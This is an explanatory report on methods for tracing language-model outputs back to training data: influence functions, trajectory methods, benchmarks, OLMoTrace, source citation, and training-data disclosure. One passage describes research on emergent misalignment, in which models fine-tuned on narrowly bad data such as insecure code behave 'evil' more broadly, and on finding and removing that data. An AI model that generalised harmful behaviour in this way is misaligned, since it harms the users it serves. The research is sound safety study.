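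A refinement called EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and remeasures the curvature along each one. This corrects part of the error from assuming independence, but still ignores interactions between layers. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. They covered only the multilayer perceptron layers, not the attention layers, and could search only a fraction of the training text.

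Implementation details can affect the rankings of training examples more than the choice between K-FAC and EK-FAC. When Sindlinger and colleagues compared versions on a small set of sentences, these two methods produced almost identical rankings, with correlations of at least 0.97. Processing the queries in compressed batches, as Grosse and colleagues had done, produced rankings that correlated with those of the other versions at only 0.20 to 0.75.

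### Following the training path

The standard formula uses only the finished model. Other methods follow an example's effect through the steps of training, so they don't need to assume that training reached a minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the formula for removing z from a single update, at step s of T:

change in loss on q ≈ η_s ∇L(q, θ_T)ᵀ × [product of (I − η_t H_t) over later steps t] × ∇L(z, θ_s)

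The learning rate η sets the size of each step. Leaving out z changes the parameters by η_s times its gradient, and each later step multiplies that difference by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix. With one parameter, a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step keeps 90% of the difference, so about 12% remains after 20 steps. In this simple case, an example has more influence if it appears late in training.

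Working through every training step takes a lot of computation. SOURCE, the method in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), instead divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as constant within each one, so it misses any changes within a segment. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), SOURCE also assumes that the gradients and the curvature are independent of each other.

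Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid these shortcuts by working backwards through the whole training run to calculate the slope exactly. Their only remaining approximation is to extend that slope in a straight line, as in the example with three numbers. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such calculation gives the effect of every training example on one output, and that these effects can be added up to predict the effect of removing any group. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% samples of a small language model's fine-tuning data, the predictions were very close to the results of retraining.

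MAGIC needs a new backward calculation for each output, which is why Sindlinger and colleagues left it out of their study of many queries. It also requires smooth training, meaning that doubling a tiny change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training routines aren't smooth, so developers may have to change the routine before they train the model. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that whether the attributions are valid depends on this routine. It also found that over a full run, a quantity carried backwards through the calculation can grow too large for the computer to represent.

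A method that follows the training path can still be inaccurate if it assumes the wrong optimizer. Deng and colleagues point out that earlier formulas assume SGD, a simple optimizer, while developers train most modern models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step for each parameter separately. They derived a version for AdamW and compared its estimates with the results of actual retraining. For GPT-2 at a middle learning rate, the correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.83. Their largest relative improvement, 500%, was small in absolute terms, with the correlation rising from 0.015 to 0.090.

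Higher learning rates and longer paths made the estimates worse. For a small network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.79 at the lowest learning rate and 0.21 at the highest. The straight-line approximation adds a small error at each step, larger steps add larger errors, and the errors accumulate. These methods are therefore probably least reliable for examples from early in a long pretraining run.

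### Training on the output

Because the Hessian is symmetric, swapping z and q in the influence formula doesn't change the score. Researchers can therefore work in reverse, by training the finished model on its own output and seeing which training examples it then predicts better or worse. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) do this in both directions:

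1. Make two copies of the model.
2. Train one copy for ten steps to make the output more likely, and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. Limit changes to the parameters that matter most for the training data.
3. Measure the loss of each training example under both copies, and rank the examples by the absolute difference.

This avoids calculating and storing a gradient for every training example, but each new output needs two new copies and another pass through the training data. Taking the absolute difference also discards the sign, so a training passage at the top of the ranking may have made the output less likely. In the example with three numbers, 9 would score the same for an output of 8 as for an output of 0, although it supported one and counted against the other.

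Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on small models trained on Wikipedia abstracts or on books from Project Gutenberg. They gave a model one more training step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of its output changed. With the top three Wikipedia examples, the average change was 101%. It was 83% when the ranking used only the copy that made the output less likely, and 23% when it used only the other copy. When they used just the top example, an ordinary keyword search did better than the method (159% against 134%).

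This test ignores direction too, so it favours the kind of example the method looks for. The researchers also got stronger evidence by retraining the Gutenberg model without the top-ranked examples. This raised the loss on the outputs more than removing the examples chosen by other methods did, but they tried it on only four outputs.

Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) adapt this approach to image generators in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*. They train a copy of the generator to unlearn one generated picture while it continues to train on the real images, so that it keeps its general ability. They acknowledge that unlearning the picture does not establish that a training image caused it, although earlier studies found that the picture's influence on a training image correlates with influence in the other direction.

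### A different question from leave-one-out

The influence formula assumes that there is one best set of parameters and that training has reached it. This holds for the mean of three numbers, where the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl). But the loss of a neural network usually has many low points, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the Hessian may then have zero or negative curvature in some directions, so the formula is undefined or loses its meaning.

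The usual remedy is to replace H with a related matrix G, called the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature, and to add a small constant λ in every direction:

∇L(q)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that influence functions measure something different when applied to neural networks. They traced the gap between influence estimates and retraining to five sources. Most of the gap came from starting at the trained model instead of from scratch, adding the damping term λ, and stopping training early. The linear approximation and errors in solving the equations contributed much less.

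They showed that the altered formula closely approximates a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To calculate it, researchers start with the trained model and adjust it to predict z slightly worse, while penalising changes to its parameters and to its predictions on the training data. The table shows the rank correlation between influence estimates and three possible targets for five networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The researchers removed 20 examples, one at a time.

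| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates are almost useless for predicting the result of retraining from scratch, but they match the PBRF fairly well or very well. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people assumed, and that this quantity is sometimes the better one to estimate. If a model has not finished training, retraining it further without z also improves it in ways unrelated to z. The PBRF leaves out that extra training, and it is good enough for uses such as finding mislabelled examples.

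Even an accurate estimate of the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) doesn't answer every question about a training example's influence. Suppose a doctor asks whether a hospital chatbot would have suggested lymphoma if it had never trained on a particular letter. The PBRF instead estimates how the finished chatbot would change if it partly forgot the letter. If the letter helped the chatbot learn early on to rely on letterheads, forgetting it afterwards might make little difference. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss such changes, including the formation of complex circuits during training. They checked their calculations against the PBRF but did not test how well it captures the effects of training.

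### Random variation and groups

Because retraining is sensitive to chance, Ilyas and Engstrom divide the expected squared error of an estimate into two parts:

(estimate − average result over many runs)² + variance between runs

Training runs on the same data differ when the starting parameters and the order of the examples vary, and attribution methods can't predict that variance from the data. Ilyas and Engstrom eliminate it by fixing both, and then predict how that specific run would have gone with different data. This suits someone who wants to explain one model, but it requires a full record of the training run, which outsiders rarely have. Averaging over several runs would give an example's typical effect instead.

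The effect of removing a group of examples is harder to estimate. The formula adds up the effects of removing each member, which fails if the members can substitute for one another. Bae and colleagues found that the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed more examples.

MAGIC's success with random 1% samples doesn't settle this, because removing a random 1% of the training data would take out only about five of the hospital's 500 lymphoma letters, and the model could learn the same shortcut from the rest. Serrà and colleagues give an example of substitution in image generators. They removed a random 40% of the training images and retrained from scratch, and the new model's pictures looked very similar to the original model's when both started from the same noise.

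### Duplicates and outliers

Duplicates reduce one another's scores. Suppose the training data is 1, 2 and forty copies of 9, so that the mean is 8.64. The model already predicts 9 well, so the gradient for each copy is small, and the formula estimates that removing one copy would lower the mean by only 0.0085. With only one 9 in the data, alongside 1 and 2, the estimate was 1.67. The estimates for all forty copies add up to 0.34, but removing them all would lower the mean by 7.14, to 1.5.

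If the training data contains forty copies of a hospital letter, each copy might rank low on a list of influential examples even if the copies together had a large effect on the output. Near-duplicates cause the same problem and are harder to spot.

Unusual examples cause the opposite problem. An example that the model predicts badly tends to have a large gradient, so it can receive a high score for many unrelated outputs. In the hospital's files, such an example could be a garbled scan or a letter with the wrong diagnosis. Chang and colleagues keep such examples from dominating the rankings by scaling every gradient to the same length, so that the score depends only on how closely the gradients' directions match. Serrà and colleagues similarly divide each change in loss by the combined size of the losses before and after.

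The drawback of scaling is that the score no longer estimates how much the loss would change. In the example with three numbers, the gradients for 1, 2 and 9 are 3, 2 and −5, and scaling turns them into 1, 1 and −1. The ranking then no longer reflects that removing 9 would move the mean most. A letter about a rare disease might have a large gradient because the chatbot had a lot to learn from it, and scaling would lower its score along with that of the garbled scan.

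## Tests of whether influence estimates find the right training data

Any influence method can rank the whole training set, so some examples always come out on top, even if they had nothing to do with the output. Retraining a large model to check the ranking usually costs too much, so researchers have built tests in which they already know some of the examples that should rank near the top. They often compare the results with those of an ordinary keyword search.

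### Stating an answer and causing it

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced the first benchmark of this kind in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). They call the task fact tracing, which means finding the training examples that taught a model a particular fact. According to *TRAK* (2023), researchers fine-tune a language model on a set of abstracts, choose facts that are new to it, and check whether a method ranks the abstracts expressing each fact near the top.

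For comparison, Akyürek and colleagues used BM25, a keyword search that scores a passage by how many of the query's words it contains and gives rare words more weight. BM25 doesn't use the model, yet it was more precise than both the methods that compare gradients and those that compare numerical representations of the texts. They name gradient saturation as one obstacle. A passage that the model has already learned well can score close to zero, however much the model once learned from it.

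Chang and colleagues made the task much harder. They used 5,415 facts and searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, of which an average of 2.5 state any given fact. Earlier studies had hidden the right sentences among only 300 others. One measure of success is the mean reciprocal rank:

MRR = average over all facts of 1 / (rank of the first sentence that states the fact)

A method that always ranked the right sentence second would score 0.5. The gradient method from *TRAK* scored 0.401 in the small version of the task and 0.001 in the full one, so success among a few hundred candidates is weak evidence that a method will work among millions.

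Chang and colleagues measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed after one extra training step on a retrieved sentence. BM25 was better at finding sentences that stated the fact, while their method, TrackStar, was better at finding sentences that changed the probability. The two kinds of sentence overlapped more as the model and its training text grew. Some of TrackStar's top results only reinforced a general expectation. For a prompt about which country Carleton College is in, such a sentence might be about other colleges in the United States.

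A passage supports an answer if a reader could use it to check the answer, and causes the answer if the model would have answered differently without it. For example, a textbook page in the hospital's files might say that the symptoms the chatbot cited can indicate lymphoma. That page supports the chatbot's suggestion, but the letters with the cancer centre's letterhead caused it. A doctor needs the textbook page to judge whether the suggestion is medically reasonable and the letters to decide whether to trust the chatbot.

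The extra training step is an imperfect test of cause, because the finished model may have little left to learn from a sentence from which it learned the fact early in training. TrackStar's advantage also doesn't hold in every experiment. In the Wikipedia experiment by Berdoz and colleagues, where keyword search found the best single example, TrackStar's top example changed the probability by 3.9%, compared with 1.6% for a random one. They left out TrackStar's correction for what the queries have in common and counted both increases and decreases in probability, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But keyword search can evidently find influential examples as well as relevant ones.

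### What models draw on for facts and for reasoning

Early work on large models suggested that influence scores depend heavily on wording. Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential training examples became more abstractly related to the output as models grew, but influence fell almost to zero when they reversed the order of key phrases. A training sentence that names a country and then its capital might score high for a query in the same order but close to zero for a query that names the capital first.

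In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether models use their training data differently for facts and for reasoning. They gave 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions to each of two Cohere Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. A typical factual question was about the name and height of the world's tallest mountain. The reasoning questions involved doing two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line, and solving simple equations. The researchers used only types of problem that the model solved at least 80% of the time.

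They then used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens in all, for their influence on each full answer, including its reasoning trace. To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each score by the information in the answer:

adjusted influence = influence / −ln P(answer)

The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the 7B model and 30% for the 35B model. They almost never contained the answers to reasoning questions, even when those answers were elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The results of the intermediate reasoning steps were usually missing from those 500 too.

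In three of the four combinations of model and task, documents that influenced the answer to one reasoning question tended to have a similar influence on answers to others of the same type. This was not true of factual questions. The similarity was strongest for questions about slopes. For most of these, the top 100 documents included several that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematics. Individual documents also usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from many documents and were not retrieving stored answers.

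If so, showing a user the single most influential document would explain a reasoning answer poorly, much as attribution decay makes a single training image a poor explanation of a generated picture. Naming a kind of document, such as worked examples of slopes, would be more accurate. Even then, "the model learned this from code" would be too simple, because code was common both among the documents that made reasoning answers more likely and among those that made them less likely.

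The difference between 55% and 30% doesn't establish that larger models rely less on documents containing the answer. Only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same for both models, and Ruis and colleagues chose the questions so that each model got half of them wrong. The sample of documents also left out most of the pretraining text, so some answers may have been in documents that nobody scored. The researchers tested the method by removing influential documents from a 7B model's fine-tuning data and retraining. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed random documents or those chosen by gradient similarity. They could not run this test on pretraining data, which their main conclusions are about.

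Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty over whether fine-tuning had converged. Their most basic objection was that changing a model's parameters doesn't necessarily change its behaviour.

### Removing a property and then searching for it

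Sindlinger and colleagues point out that earlier tests on pretraining data didn't establish that the top examples had the relevant property. A training sentence might score highly because it shares some other feature with the query. Their own test reuses the models from their filtering experiments, which were trained with and without the sentences containing a certain grammatical phenomenon or fact.

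The test items are again pairs, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers kept the pairs that the full model judged correctly and the filtered model did not, since the removed sentences probably made the difference. They then asked each influence method to find those sentences among about 5 million. To focus on the property itself, they ranked each training sentence z by a contrast:

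contrast = influence of z on the correct sentence − influence of z on the incorrect one

The table gives the percentage of the top ten results that had the target property, for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Correct and incorrect sentence | Pairs | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
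| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC did best on all four phenomena. For facts, TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. However, at most 35% of the top ten results mentioned both halves of the fact, and only 26% did for a model trained on Wikipedia. That is still far better than chance, because very few of the 5 million sentences mention both halves of any one fact.

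BM25 scored 100% on "himself" and "herself". It scored about the same as K-FAC on "Which girls ran?" and below the best influence method on everything else. The perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had defined the target sentences by the presence of words like "himself", and the two test sentences differ only in that word. A keyword search on the difference therefore looks for the same words that define the target. BM25 ignores word order and can't distinguish "Which girls ran?" from "Which ran girls?", so its score on that test shows that a method can do fairly well without detecting the rule.

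The contrast also explains why BM25 did worse on facts here than in the earlier studies. When "Paris is in France" is compared with "Paris is in Germany", BM25 searches for "France", whether or not a sentence mentions Paris. It did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone. Using only that statement is also closer to how people would use these methods, since someone asking about a chatbot's answer doesn't usually have a matching wrong answer to compare it with. But for "himself" and "anymore", the influence methods needed the contrast to work well.

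### Are the other results irrelevant?

Many of the results that lacked the target property were still related to it. A top result for "The boy hurt himself" might resemble "The boy hurt his knee", which also links "boy" to a masculine word. For "anymore", some results contained only a negative or only a word like "anymore", rather than both.

The influence methods still seemed to favour identical words. Among K-FAC's correct results for reflexives in the largest model, 96% contained the same reflexive as the test sentence. A model may have learned the general rule from all reflexives together, but a user reading these results would see little evidence of that.

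For facts in the Wikipedia model, Sindlinger and colleagues sorted K-FAC's top ten results into overlapping groups. About 66% mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Another 4% to 9% stated the same relation with a different answer, for example by mentioning Germany and "capital of". About 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the fragments to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text.

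However, sentences that name only one half of a fact may be real causes, as Oji and colleagues' experiment with Persian text suggested. Counting every such sentence as a miss may therefore make the influence methods look worse than they are.

The right answers are also less certain for facts than for grammar. In the Wikipedia experiment, 261 facts were correct only in the full model, but 158 were correct only in the filtered one. If filtering and chance can produce 158 gains, they may also account for many of the 261 losses, and the removed sentences would then be the wrong thing to look for. For "There are few cars", the figures were 69 and 1, so the right answers are much more certain. The grammatical filters also made mistakes. In a hand-checked sample for "Which girls ran?", only 62% of the sentences the filter selected had the right structure, and it missed 38% of the sentences with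 that structure.

These GPT-2-style models had one training run per condition, and the results may differ in larger models. For reflexives, a considerably larger share of the top results had the target property in the models trained on less text. Sindlinger and colleagues connect this with Grosse's finding that larger models draw on more abstractly related examples. If that connection is right, the top examples for a large model may be correct but harder for a reader to recognise as relevant.

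### Tracing a concept instead of an output

One response to the problem of matching words is to change what the method traces. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on a particular output with the strength of a concept inside the model. The concept is a direction v in the model's activations a, such as a feature from a sparse autoencoder. The influence of training example z, for a test prompt x, becomes

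∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Only the first factor differs from the ordinary influence formula. The score now estimates how z affected the activity of, for example, a flattery direction, rather than how it affected the exact words of one flattering reply.

Researchers tested influence estimates on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code, also behaves badly elsewhere. They fine-tuned two open models on datasets that were half harmless and half bad, ranked the examples by influence on a direction for "evil" behaviour, removed some and retrained. Another language model scored how evil the retrained models were. Removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced the score more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could produce a model far more evil than one trained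 on all the data. These results are stronger evidence than a list of plausible examples because the researchers changed the data and measured the effect.

Kowal and colleagues also compare how the two methods explain a single answer. A model had responded to a question about revenge by recommending an illegal weapon, with asides about identity checks, privacy and free speech. They grouped the influential training examples by autoencoder features. Ordinary influence functions picked out legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while Concept Influence picked out oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality. The second list is easier to connect with the behaviour, but Concept Influence had been set up to look for evil. They report that its top feature scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top one from ordinary influence functions, but this comparison means little because one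 score measures a change in activation and the other a change in loss.

Much simpler methods sometimes work equally well. A "vector filter" uses no gradients and scores an example by v · a(z), how strongly the example activates the concept. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. On mathematics problems with deliberate mistakes, it sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. But on a real collection of conversations, it gave the best result of any method. Fine-tuning on the 5% it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as fine-tuning on the full collection (67) and lowered the evil score from about 2.3 to 0.8 out of 100.

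All these methods require the user to know which concept to ask about. The hospital would find the letterhead this way only if someone already suspected it and had built a direction for it. With a direction for "lymphoma", the method might return many letters about lymphoma, and the doctor would then have to notice what else they had in common.

### How far the methods agree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods, which used four sources of information: gradients, a model's internal states, text embeddings from separate models, and shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven open models on five datasets and had every method rank 1,000 training documents in each case. Rankings from methods that used different sources agreed little, and this held across models.

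Another test measured how often one method's scores correctly predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods that used the same source. Between methods with different sources, it passed 65% only when one method compared shared words and the other compared embeddings.

Some gradient methods did well on this prediction test even though the average correlation between their full rankings was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement about the relative importance of documents. But their predictor learns a separate rule for each query, and that rule can be to reverse the order. Apart from ties and sampling error,

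prediction accuracy = (1 + |τ|) / 2

where τ is the rank correlation for that query, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. Two methods with exactly opposite rankings would therefore score 100%. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero suggests that the methods ranked documents in similar orders for some queries and in roughly opposite orders for others, which would be serious for anyone relying on the top of the list.

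The researchers also read some of the closest matches. BM25 often chose documents because they shared a prompt template, such as an instruction to adopt a persona. Several other methods grouped documents by the behaviour they taught. For example, they matched refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date. The topics are unrelated, but both kinds of document teach a model to give a fixed reply instead of solving a task.

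### Reading a list when methods disagree

Disagreement between the methods doesn't necessarily mean that one has failed, because they measure different things. A user who wants to check a fact can use BM25's list, since they only need to know whether a passage supports the fact, not whether it caused the answer.

The training examples that these methods rank highly are only possible causes of an output. Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both can rank an example highly just for sharing wording with the output. An example missing from the lists may still have contributed, since duplicates and well-learned passages can score low.

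The hospital could test which letters caused its chatbot's lymphoma suggestion, because fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat. It could compare the top letters from several methods and find that they share the letterhead. It could then remove every letter with that letterhead, retrain, and compare the result with retraining after removing the same number of letters at random. If only the first removal changed the suggestion, the hospital would have good evidence that those letters caused it as a group.

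Nobody outside a large developer can run that test on a commercial model's pretraining data, so disputes over such models may depend on the rankings alone. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken rankings could lead to unfair payments to the people whose work a model trained on. Schoenegger and Roth add that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and present the one that supports their claim. Choosing the method before seeing its results would prevent this.

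## Searching and disclosing the training data

When a developer publishes a model's training text, anyone can search it for phrases the model produces. The research institute Ai2 offers a tool for this with its open OLMo models. The tool highlights phrases in an answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents from every stage of training. These documents contain 4.6 trillion tokens, nearly thirty times as much text as TrackStar searched.

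### How OLMoTrace finds a match

Reading 4.6 trillion tokens for every answer would take far too long, so the researchers sort the text in advance. Their index, a suffix array, lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. For the invented text "the needle was built for the fair", the list would be:

1. built for the fair
2. fair
3. for the fair
4. needle was built for the fair
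5. the fair
6. the needle was built for the fair
7. was built for the fair

Suppose a model writes "the needle stands". The phrase falls alphabetically between entries 5 and 6, so the longest match must be at the start of one of those two. Entry 5 shares only "the", while entry 6 shares "the needle". A single lookup therefore finds the longest match from a given starting point, and the tool does one lookup for each token in the answer.

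Each lookup halves the list about 40 times, with two disk reads each time. The index is in 12 parts, so one token takes 40 × 2 × 12 = 960 reads. At 80,000 reads a second, a 100-token answer takes 1.2 seconds. In a test on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and fetching excerpts took 4.46 seconds on average.

Most matches are trivial, since any answer contains phrases like "one of the most". The tool selects and ranks them in five steps:

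1. Find the longest matching phrases, without cutting words in half or running past the end of a sentence or line.
2. Multiply together the frequencies of each phrase's tokens in the training data. Keep the phrases with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten excerpts containing each phrase, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping phrases, and merge excerpts from the same document.
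5. Rank the documents with BM25, the keyword search, using the user's prompt and the model's answer together as the query.

The second step favours long phrases and rare words. For four words that each make up 1% of the text, the product is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. For two words that each make up 0.001%, it is one in 10 billion, so the tool would keep the shorter phrase first. When Liu and colleagues ranked phrases by length instead, the documents were less relevant.

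GPT-4o rated the documents for relevance from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.82, and 63% of the top documents scored at least 2, meaning they were on topic. The rest were off topic or too general. GPT-4o's ratings mostly agreed with a human expert's on an earlier version (a correlation of 0.73).

The paper covers three OLMo models available by April 2025. A later model with different training data would need a new index, so these figures may not hold for the 2026 Olmo models.

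### The Space Needle and the limits of a match

In one of the paper's examples, OLMo wrote that "the space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool highlighted the phrase and listed ten documents containing it. A user can open a document to read the surrounding text, and most documents from pretraining come with a link to the original web page.

The match shows that this exact wording was in the model's training data. Liu and colleagues warn that it does not show that any of the ten documents caused the answer. The model may have learned the same fact from other pages that word it differently, and the tool would not find those pages.

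Liu and colleagues present this example as fact checking, but they also say that the documents are not supporting evidence for the answer. The warning is sensible because a search for the model's own words mostly finds pages that make the same claim. If OLMo had given the wrong year and a website had made the same mistake in the same words, the tool would have highlighted that phrase too. The user still has to judge whether the page is reliable.

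The paper's mathematical example is weaker. OLMo solved a competition problem that involved counting the ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the tool found the same line of working, which gives 210, in data from the later stages of training. Almost anyone would write the calculation that way, so the match is poor evidence that the model copied it, especially as Ruis and colleagues almost never found the answers to reasoning questions in the most influential documents.

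Exact matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming identifiers, such as variable names. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method, HST, on snippets of 7 tokens, but trailed it by 30 to 45 points of mean reciprocal rank on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Every new name interrupted the match, leaving fragments so common that the true source no longer came first.

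How a tool selects phrases can also affect the results. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B and found little word-for-word overlap with the training data. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. These shares are weak evidence that the model copies its reasoning but not its verdicts from the training data, because a verdict is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it, and a tool that prefers long, unusual phrases would rarely select one.

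### Training a model to name its sources

Another approach is to have the model cite its own training documents. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) put an identifier for each document in the training text so that the model would learn to connect the document with its identifier.

Researchers created 100,000 short documents, each combining facts about two to four invented people. One document, identified as "bro-goo-aus-joh", stated that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams and gave facts about people called Brown, Goodwin and Austin. The researchers continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on all the documents. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of them and cite the source each time, and tested it on questions about the other half. The training resembles Codella's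 method, with a citation in place of the explanation. The researchers knew the right citation because each fact appeared in only one document, apart from reshuffled copies.

When the researchers put the identifier only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model could rarely cite documents outside the fine-tuning set. They suspect that it had linked the identifier to the document as a whole and not to the individual facts. When they repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the new questions correctly. Its first-choice citation was right for 47.3% of those, so about 42% of all answers were both correct and correctly cited.

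Repeating the identifier made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. An alternative method put the identifier once at the end of the document and trained the model to give its answer, recite the rest of the document, and then give the identifier. This also produced reasonable citations and harmed the model's predictions less, but it made training and answering slower.

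To cite correctly, the model also needed to train on copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Copying facts into other documents instead improved its answers but not its citations. Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence, and the model linked identifiers to the wrong facts unless it was blocked from attending to the previous document.

The model may have matched surnames in the identifiers to the person named in the question. With random eight-digit identifiers, its citations were still right for 39.8% of correct answers, so it was doing more than matching names. Its answers were more accurate with random identifiers, at 95.9%.

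More than half the citations were still wrong. A reader could not easily have spotted the wrong ones, because the researchers restricted the model to identifiers in the training data, so every citation pointed to a real document.

In real text, many documents state the same fact, so the document a model cites could support its answer without having caused it. Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by adding identifiers only to reliable sources, such as Wikipedia. That would help readers check facts, but they most need to know the source when the model has learned something from an unreliable page, and those pages would have no identifiers.

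The method also works only when an answer comes from a specific source that the model can cite. The hospital could number its referral letters and train the chatbot to cite them, but the chatbot learned to associate the cancer centre's letterhead with lymphoma from many letters together, so it could not cite any single letter as the source.

### How much developers disclose

Outsiders can't index text they don't have or add identifiers to someone else's training data, so they depend on what developers release, and most developers release little.

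*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information about their main models. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers introduced 55 new questions and made some others stricter, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that companies became that much more secretive, but some had stopped disclosing things they used to disclose. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

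Twelve of the questions cover how companies acquire their data, and the average score on these was 31%. Five cover the data's properties: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subject areas, whether any third party has access to it, and whether outsiders could reproduce it. The average score on these was 15%, the lowest of any topic, and eight companies scored zero, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

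Training data composition explains many of a model's behaviors, but it is among the things companies disclose least. AI21 Labs scored 92% on disclosing how it acquired its data but zero on disclosing the data's properties. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let people download their models, but the only data property they disclosed was size. IBM met every requirement in both categories, which shows that a commercial developer can disclose this information, though doing so may be easier for IBM than for companies facing copyright lawsuits.

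Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open model releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

### The European summary

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. According to the act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, and should help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights.

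*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the six-page template for these summaries that the European Commission's AI Office published in July 2025. Its first section covers the provider, the model and the broad types of data, such as text or images. The second lists data sources under headings that include public datasets, private datasets, scraped web data, user data and synthetic data. The third covers how the provider respected limits on text and data mining and removed illegal content.

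The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it, and providers could not face penalties, until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duty took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for published summaries and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from other developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and scored all five on 242 points.

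| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
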